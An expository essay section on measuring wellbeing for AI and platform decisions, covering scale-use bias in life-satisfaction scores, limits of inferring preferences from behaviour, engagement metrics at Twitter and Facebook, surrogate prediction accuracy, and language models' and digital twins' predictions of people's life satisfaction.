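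Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested whether people use rating scales in the same way in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate their own lives from 0 to 100 and to answer 18 calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. Some questions were visual, such as how dark a circle is, while others described an invented person and asked how well that person's life was going. Respondents who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own lives highly, and those who spread their calibration answers widely tended to do the same when rating their own lives.

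Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers per person describe these habits well:

$$r_i=\alpha_i+\gamma_i s.$$

Here $s$ is the answer an average respondent would give, $r_i$ is the answer person $i$ gives, $\alpha_i$ shifts all of that person's answers up or down, and $\gamma_i$ stretches or squeezes them. Surveying the same person before and after a change removes the shift, because it affects both answers equally, but not the stretch. If the nurse's $\gamma$ is 2, the nurse will report a drop of 6 points out of 100 where an average respondent would report a drop of 3.

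Correcting for people's habits matters more for some questions than for others. It barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the links for anxiety. People's habits differed less around the typical life satisfaction score than around the typical anxiety score.

Estimates of inequality changed most. The variance in reported wellbeing fell by more than half once Benjamin and colleagues removed random error and differences in scale use. Much of the apparent gap between the happiest and unhappiest people in a survey may therefore come from how they answer. However, the sample was not representative, and the correction deals only with habits that people carry from one kind of question to another, which made up about three-fifths of the differences in scale use.

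The assumption that the steps on a life satisfaction scale are equal has had a more thorough test. In the latest version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction, then place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, spaced as they had understood them when answering. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, about 36% said they wanted the spacing to be perfectly even.

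Kaiser and Lepinteur scored how uneven the steps were on each person's scale, from 0 if all the steps were equal to 1 if a single step covered the whole distance. The average was about 0.17. A scale with five steps of half the normal size and five of one and a half times the normal size would score about the same. They call this mild, but a one-point fall on such a scale can be three times as large in one place as in another.

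They also re-ran published research to see how much uneven steps could change its results. In the first version, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), which covered more than 30,000 estimates, plausible unevenness could turn an apparent benefit into a harm, or the reverse, in about 20% of the wellbeing results. In the 2026 version, which covers over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers, the share is about 25%. It rises to about 60% if researchers assume only that a higher number means a better life.

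Those percentages overstate the problem, because most of the estimates are for background variables that the papers never discuss. When a result that the papers relied on was statistically significant at the 5% level, plausible unevenness almost never reversed it.

A reversal also requires that some people gain while others lose. Suppose a new recommendation system lowers one person from 3 to 2 and raises another from 7 to 9. The average rises by half a point, but if the step between 2 and 3 is three times the normal size, the loss outweighs the gain. If everyone had moved down, no respacing of the scale could have turned the result into a benefit. We can therefore be more confident that an AI harmed a street full of residents when all of them became worse off than we can be about whether a platform that helps some people and hurts others is good or bad overall.

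The relative sizes of effects held up much less well. Across nine papers and data sets, Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effect of unemployment on wellbeing with the effect of income. With plausible unevenness, the average ratio between them ranged from −2 to −5. Separately, using data on 1.2 million Americans, they calculated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone on the median income, it was about $226,000 a year with equal steps, but between $186,000 and $312,000 with plausible unevenness. The Treasury's £16,000 also comes from a relationship between income and satisfaction, so the same doubt probably applies to it.

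The neutral point has the weakest evidence of all. The nurse's 0.3-point loss doesn't depend on it, but the value of a longer life does. Someone who gains ten years at a satisfaction of 7 gains

$$10\times(7-n)$$

Ten years at a life satisfaction of 7 amount to $10(7 - n)$ WELLBYs, where $n$ is the neutral point. The total is 60 if the neutral point is 1 and 50 if it is 2. MacLennan and Stead chose 1, although a small British survey had put it at around 2. They thought 2 was too high because far more people report scores of 2 or below than take their own lives. That inference is shaky, since people can stay alive for the sake of their families or out of fear.

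The choice of neutral point also affects the nurse's loss in pounds, because the QALY-based price of a WELLBY depends on it. With a neutral point of 2, a WELLBY would be worth about £11,700 instead of £10,000. The choice matters more for charity evaluators. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* describes a dispute over how to compare preventing malaria deaths with treating depression. That comparison depends partly on how good the lives saved would be. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, was still reviewing estimates of the neutral point in September 2026 (*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, 2026).

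### Which uses survive

Defenders of life satisfaction scores accept that nobody has proved the assumptions. The Happier Lives Institute, summarizing its research on the question, says that some evidence supports each condition and no strong evidence contradicts it. It concludes that researchers should treat scores as comparable quantities until they learn otherwise, and that they may be able to correct the data if people do use the scales differently. The institute's pilot survey of 128 people tentatively supported the assumption that steps on the scale are roughly equal, but was too small to show whether people use the scale alike.

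The newer studies support part of this defence. Calibration questions show that some correction is possible, but the evidence rules out exactly equal steps, so the defence works only for approximate comparisons. The precision needed depends on the question. Estimating a price per WELLBY requires steps closer to equal than showing that noise makes people less satisfied.

Critics of wellbeing scores need a better alternative, and other survey measures have similar weaknesses. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that changing the assumed distances between points on the response scale could reverse 41% of the wellbeing results in the five leading economics journals, compared with 56% of results on attitudes to risk and 58% on trust. Stated willingness to pay has its own biases, and it counts a cleaner's welfare for less than a lawyer's because the cleaner has less money.

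Life satisfaction data can therefore show whether a group gained or lost, provided the statistical evidence is strong and most people moved in the same direction. The data work best when similar groups answer the same question, ideally after random assignment, which should spread people with unusual answering habits evenly across the groups. Results that only just reach statistical significance deserve little trust. When the steps between points on the answer scale were allowed to be plausibly uneven, about 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost their significance, whereas 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant however uneven the steps were.

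Comparisons between countries are also doubtful. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares an ordinary life-satisfaction question with the Cantril ladder, which asks people to place their lives between the worst and best possible. The two questions produce different national rankings. A company that surveyed its users with one question and non-users abroad with the other could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in welfare.

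Ranking harms is reasonable when one is many times larger than another, but not when they are close. Suppose using the nurse's street saves drivers time worth £500 over the year. Her loss is greater on all three measures that give a money value, so the app should use the main road. If the time saved is worth £3,500, the QALY estimate favours the drivers, but the central WELLBY estimate favours the nurse. An analyst should then report both figures and explain that the QALY estimate leaves out most of what bad sleep does to her.

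## What behaviour shows about wellbeing and what it hides

Estimating the nurse's loss with real figures requires evidence about her life, and evidence of behaviour is usually the easiest to get. Nobody has asked her how she sleeps, but a shop may have a record of her buying blackout blinds, and an estate agent may know that she wants to move.

### The case for trusting choices

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s. It assumes that people choose what they prefer from the options they have. If a nurse pays £900 for thicker bedroom windows and gets nothing from them but quiet, then quiet is worth at least £900 to her.

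Economists have good reasons to like this kind of evidence. The £900 is real money, so the nurse has no motive to exaggerate. She knows things about her own life that no official does, such as how tired she can be and still work safely. And nobody else has to decide what is good for her. Survey answers, by contrast, may not predict behaviour and may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

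The inference is weaker when people do nothing. If the nurse rents her flat and the landlord refuses to change the windows, she buys nothing, and an analyst who looked only at purchases would conclude that she doesn't value quiet. Even when people act, their choices can differ from what is good for them.

People are sometimes mistaken about the facts when they make a choice. Suppose a painter gives up a teaching job because she thinks strangers are buying her work, when the buyer is really her brother. Her choice shows that she would rather be a successful painter than a teacher, but not that she would rather live off her brother than teach.

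People sometimes lack self-control. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach.

People also make choices for the sake of others. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off. A daughter who moves to a noisy street to look after her father may hate the noise, but her choice of where to live makes it look as if she doesn't mind it.

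The hardest choices to interpret are those of people who have stopped wanting what they can't get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and discrimination. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India, earned less than the men for heavier work, and did not protest. Her years at the kiln show only that she preferred it to the few other options she had. The beginners whose easy programming tasks go to AI agents could likewise lose interest in open-source work, and a later analyst may think they never had any.

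Behaviour can still be informative, but interpreting it requires knowing what people believed, whom they were acting for and what else they could have done. A company can ask its users about these things, but for third parties it often has only their behaviour.

### Why watching more does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation is enough by itself to separate people's mistakes from their real preferences.

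They gave the observer every advantage. The AI in their set-up knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It then tries to split the policy into two parts. One is a reward function $R$, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if together they produce the policy:

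$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Suppose the nurse closes her window when there is traffic and opens it when there is none. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | $R$: she likes quiet | Closes the window when there is traffic |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | $-R$: she likes noise | Closes the window when there is traffic |
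| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0: she doesn't care | Closes the window when there is traffic |

The second row always works. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. The two minus signs then cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

The third row is even more general, because a planner that ignores rewards fits any reward function. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation of the nurse could rule any of them out. But acting on them would affect her very differently. An app that acted on the second would send more cars past her window. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem that, whatever an AI does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible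 shortfall.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, and "she likes quiet and acts accordingly" certainly sounds simpler than "she loves noise and always does the opposite of what she wants". Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But the indifferent explanation is just the policy with a reward of zero attached, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. And turning a sensible explanation into its opposite only requires two minus signs. For every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, and some small constant $c$,

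$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c,\qquad |K(-p,-R)-K(p,R)|\le c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details.

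Breaking the tie requires normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. Assuming that people usually get what they want would rule out the second and third rows. Researchers more often assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose with some randomness but are exponentially more likely to pick better options. Under this assumption, a nurse who almost always closes the window must value quiet. But this assumption treats errors as random, and real errors often repeat. If a man never claims a benefit because the form confuses him, noisy rationality implies that he doesn't want the money.

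Observers can easily overlook the assumptions they make when they infer someone's wants from her behaviour. Suppose Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and Bob is betting as though he has that pair. She matches his bet, so they show their cards. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob is probably bluffing. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and believes he has the winning pair. Most people would assume the first, but nothing in this hand supports it over the second. Watching her play other hands would help only because observers already assume a good deal about how people behave.

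People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share many of these assumptions. So an analyst can still learn from behaviour, but should state which assumptions the estimate depends on. Asking the nurse replaces a doubtful assumption about her rationality with a milder one, that she knows whether she sleeps badly and will answer honestly. Some assumption is still needed because her answer is also behaviour.

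### Inferring wishes from what people leave behind

An AI may be able to learn about people it has never seen by examining the places where they live. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention that there is a vase in the way. Because she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it on purpose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) has a similar example, in which a pristine carpet next to a paved path suggests that people don't want anyone to walk on it.

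Alice is the robot's principal, but the inference doesn't depend on her instructions. The robot could make the same inference about a neighbour who has never spoken to it.

To make the inference, the robot considers everything that could have happened before it arrived. Let $\theta$ be a list of weights for how much Alice cares about each feature of the room, such as broken vases. Let $s_0$ be the state of the room when the robot first sees it, and $s_{-T}$ its state $T$ steps earlier. The probability of finding the room as it is, given what Alice cares about, is

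$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)$ is the chance that Alice takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the chance that this action leads to the next state. The product gives the probability of one possible past, and the sum covers every past that ends in the room as the robot finds it. The robot then looks for the weights that make this total probability highest, with a mild preference for small weights. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice is noisily rational, the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

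Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001. If she cares a lot, it almost certainly survives, so an intact vase is about a thousand times more likely. But if walking on the carpet leaves no mark, the carpet looks the same whether or not she minds people walking on it, and the robot can't learn her preference from it.

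Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms, where they added the robot's inferred weights to its instructions. The robot avoided the vase and went round a moving toy train, whereas a robot that tried to keep everything as it was broke the train to stop it moving. When the robot found two apples in a basket, it picked more apples. When it saw that somebody had used up a battery to keep the train running, it put in the next one.

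The method failed when the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. She had never had a reason to avoid it, so its survival wasn't evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. Simpler methods that penalised any disruption avoided the vase. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken the vase.

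This weakness matters a lot for third parties. The residents of the quiet street have never controlled whether through traffic uses it, so the method could not use the quiet as evidence of what they want. A handwritten sign saying that a night worker is asleep would be good evidence, because somebody chose to put it up. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People badly want the air to contain it, but they did not put it there, so a robot could not infer this wish from its presence.

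The robot also needs to know how the world works, for example that broken vases don't mend themselves, and in these tests the researchers chose the relevant features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this hand-coding with learned models. Its method reproduced a skill in a physics simulator, given a single state from a demonstration of that skill. Working out what the people on a street want is much harder. Landlords, councils and residents all shape a street, and it mostly reflects the wishes of those with the power to change it. Tenants whose landlord forbids gardening will have a bare courtyard, however much they like flowers.

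### How heavy use can go with low welfare

Platforms have far more behavioural data than a robot in a strange room, but they can misinterpret it just as badly. Kleinberg and colleagues show how this could happen even at a company that only wants to make its users happy.

In their model, a user scrolls through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and has two ways of deciding whether to go on. "System 1" is impulsive and grabs the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. The outcome depends on four numbers:

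- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the user could get from spending the same time on something else.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to system 1 and keeps the user scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. System 2 enjoys an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, each of which adds $\bar v-W$ to the user's welfare. After that it would like to stop, but system 1 carries on for an average of $p/(1-p)$ more items, each of which costs the user $W$ in wasted time. The expected length of a visit, $T$, and its expected benefit to the user, $S$, are therefore

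$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero. The company can measure $T$ but not $S$.

The table works through an invented example in which $W$ is 1 and $\bar v$ is 1.5.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
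| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.83 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that made its content steadily more moreish would see visits grow from 10 items to 15 and then collapse as users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises use always gives the user zero benefit. But more interesting content can also produce visits of 15 items, with a benefit of 7.5, so the company cannot tell from the length of visits which kind of content it has.

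Moreishness is not always bad, since content that tempts system 1 may also be better. If each increase in $p$ also raised $\bar v$ by 0.4 times as much, the user's benefit would climb from 5 to 6 as $p$ rose to 0.5. It would then fall, reaching zero at about 19 items per visit. A company guided by visit length would pass this peak without noticing.

The model depends on a normative assumption of its own, that the patient self is the real one. Someone who thinks an idle evening of videos is a good use of time might disagree. The model is also optimistic in one respect, because its users can predict how much they will regret a visit and stay away if it isn't worth it. Real users may do worse, and some say they would pay to make a platform they use disappear for everyone.

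It also leaves out that people's tastes can change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that never offers harmful items, though users may find them elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, penalising the recommender for harm doesn't change what it should recommend, because the items users are most likely to click are already the best at keeping them away from harmful ones. This no longer holds once users' tastes drift towards what they have chosen before. A company that assumed fixed tastes could add a harm penalty, see no reason to change its recommendations, and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

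### Testing Twitter's ranking against what users say they want

Milli and colleagues looked for a gap between Twitter users' behaviour and their stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of them. The algorithm picked tweets mainly by predicting what the person would engage with. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

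The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger readers felt after political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
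| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so by that standard they prefer it. But when asked, people rated the tweets it chose only slightly higher overall, and they rated the political ones lower.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by how much the person wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan. They were also less hostile, but almost entirely because they contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. For the people being attacked, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted was hardly better than ranking them by what users clicked. An alternative version, which broke ties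 in favour of less hostile tweets, greatly reduced hostility, but it did so by adding a goal that the readers had not asked for.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and twenty tweets are a small pool to re-rank. The audit measured immediate reactions, whereas a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how people felt about the other political side.

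Newer work suggests that some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked people how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. People's values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with those the algorithm amplified (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the Republicans' correlation was slightly positive.

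Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more. They have not tested this directly, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

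### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried to reward a better kind of behaviour. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told its product teams to shift their focus from relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). One reason, according to CJR (2021), was research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's wellbeing than posts from friends and family. Stray and colleagues call the new metric "an explicit proxy for well-being", and noted in 2021 that Facebook had published nothing about the metric's effect on actual wellbeing.

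Facebook's metric scored each post by the responses it got. It gave more weight to comments, shares and emotional reactions than to likes, according to *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a blog post about the Wall Street Journal's reporting on internal memos. Posts with higher scores reached more people. The weighting probably seemed sensible, since a long exchange of comments between old friends is a better sign of a meaningful interaction than a like.

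A long exchange of insults between strangers scores just as well. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral, giving publishers a reason to make more of them. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes his example, a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care got little attention.

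According to Political Wire's (2021) account of the Journal's report, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged and sensational. The researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and staff warned that the change was making the platform angrier. These internal findings reached the public through journalists, so they are better evidence of what Facebook knew than of how much anyone's welfare fell.

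The metric failed because Facebook's reward changed what it measured. Suppose a post's score is

$$M=G+B,$$

where $G$ counts friendly exchanges and $B$ counts quarrels. As long as most comments are friendly, $M$ is a fair guide to $G$. Once a high score brings an audience, publishers will increase whichever part is cheaper to produce, and it is usually easier to start a quarrel than a friendship. The old data showed a real connection between comments and good conversations, but they came from a time when nobody was writing posts to maximise $M$.

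### Why harm to outsiders is harder to notice

Facebook found out fairly quickly that something was wrong. BuzzFeed had its own traffic figures and could email a senior executive. Facebook's researchers could study the posts and the people reading them. Even in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a company that pushes its users too far eventually finds out, because they leave.

Non-users can't escape a platform's harm by quitting. Suppose that in the example above, each item a user views lowers a non-user's welfare by 0.4, perhaps because the user is neglecting a child or spreading a rumour about a neighbour. As the content becomes more moreish and visits grow from 10 items to 15, the non-user's loss grows from 4 to 6. This loss doesn't affect the company's data, and it stops only if users quit for reasons of their own.

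Collecting more data on users doesn't help either. Let $U$ be the total effect on users and $X$ the total effect on outsiders, and let $\hat U$ and $\hat X$ be the company's estimates of them. Its overall error is

$$(\hat U-U)+(\hat X-X).$$

A survey of a few thousand users can show whether comments or visit lengths are a good guide to $U$, and a larger survey can reduce the first error, but surveying users doesn't change the second. If the company leaves outsiders out because it has never measured them, $\hat X$ is zero and the error is the entire harm or benefit to them.

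Behaviour can even make the harm appear to shrink. If the nurse can't stand the traffic, she may move away, and someone who sleeps soundly or can't afford anywhere quieter will take the flat. An analyst who studies the street a year later will find residents who have chosen to live with the noise and do nothing about it.

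## Predicting the welfare of people who were never asked

When an analyst can't learn enough from absent people's behaviour, a relative, an official or a language model can still predict what those people would say about their lives. Researchers can check such predictions by asking the people themselves, and the longest record of these checks comes from medicine.

### How well people guess for each other

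When a patient is in a coma, doctors usually ask a close relative which treatment the patient would have wanted. To find out how often relatives are right, researchers ask patients who can still answer which treatments they would want in hypothetical emergencies. They then ask each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide on the patient's behalf, to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, on a breathing machine, and the surrogate predicts whether the patient would want doctors to restart a stopped heart.

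*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

Surrogates' 68% accuracy is better than chance, since coin flips would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is too harsh in describing them as no more reliable than chance. A better comparison is with a stranger who knows what most people want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) used opinion surveys to write a crude rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1%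 chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios where both could be scored, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than most.

So surrogates who knew the patient personally were no more accurate overall than a rule that treats everyone alike. The surrogates and the rule may still have been right about different patients, since a daughter may know of an unusual wish that no general rule would predict.

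Later research gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia studies, reports median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one small study it covers, surrogates did better if they had discussed the patient's preferences, so such conversations may sometimes help after all.

Surrogates also tend to be overconfident. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 Swiss people over 50 whose partners had taken the same survey. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but the share who correctly identified those wishes ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. One reason may be that people start from their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found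 that people expected their partners to make much the same decisions as they would themselves.

### Why outsiders overestimate the harm of illness

Relatives make errors in both directions, but people who imagine an illness they don't have tend to overestimate how bad it is. In a 1978 study, healthy people rated quality of life on kidney dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56.

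The patients could have been pretending to be happier than they were, or forgetting their bad days. To test this, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, the device beeped at random moments, usually once every 90 minutes, and prompted them to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. When the healthy participants imagined being on dialysis, they underestimated how well people adapt to it. They also underestimated their own mood, while the patients estimated theirs accurately.

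Only about a third of the patients approached agreed to take part, and the study was too small to rule out a slight difference, but other research supports the same conclusion. In a 2021 survey of 714 American doctors, 82.4% thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* contrasts this with disabled people's own ratings, which are generally as high as other people's or only slightly lower. Researchers call this mismatch the disability paradox. In the 1999 interviews that gave it its name, 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life, according to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*. That is far more than most outsiders would guess, although nearly half of those interviewed did not report a good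 quality of life.

The mistake can change an official estimate. Health economists often value a condition by the general public's ratings of it. In *Patient versus general population health state valuations*, people with back pain rated their own health at 0.731, but it was 0.632 by the public's ratings. Curing them would therefore look 1.4 times as valuable by the public's ratings as by their own.

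### Language models' predictions of life satisfaction

A language model can make the same kind of guess for millions of people at almost no cost. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 64,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The researchers wrote a short description of each person, covering details such as age, income, health, job and country, and asked the models to estimate how satisfied that person was with life, from 0 to 10.

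The two best models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were off by 1.57 points on average. Gemma 3 27B was the worst, at 1.80, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was in between. An ordinary regression, a statistical formula fitted to real answers, was off by 1.37.

The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the answers of about 51,000 people in the same survey, which is impossible for a population nobody has surveyed. The models had an advantage too, because the descriptions they used included how healthy people felt, how much freedom they thought they had and how much they trusted institutions. A navigation company knows none of this about the night nurse, so its predictions would probably be worse.

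Many of these errors were systematic, so they would not cancel out in an average over thousands of people the way random errors mostly would. Errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. The regression had the same weakness, since any formula that predicts typical scores will miss unusual ones, but the weakness was more severe in the language models. A company that used the language models to look for badly harmed people would therefore make its least accurate predictions for the people it was trying to find.

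The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. The models underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Their errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which presumably supply less of the text that models learn from.

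Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found that the models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Healthy people also overestimate the harm of poor health. Most of the models gave too much weight to education as well.

One explanation is that models rely on which ideas appear close together in text. To test this, the researchers gave four models fake research papers claiming that people who hear unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked about circumstances in between, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. Three of the models predicted a gradual change in satisfaction between the two extremes, and the direction reversed when the claims were reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions hardly changed. These results are suggestive, but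 the models had only resemblance to go on, so the test doesn't prove that they treat real circumstances the same way.

When the researchers added a sentence telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied than people elsewhere, its errors for that region fell substantially, though a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the sentence did not mention that region.

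### Digital twins

All four of those models are now old, and they had only a short description of each person. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent (a language model that answers as a particular person or kind of person would) built from far more data about one real person. Much of the research on digital twins uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. Researchers put a person's answers into the prompt and ask the model how that person would answer a new question.

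*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people from this dataset with their digital twins in 19 new studies, on 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article and interest in a job. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between real and predicted answers, as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers.

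| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with the full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

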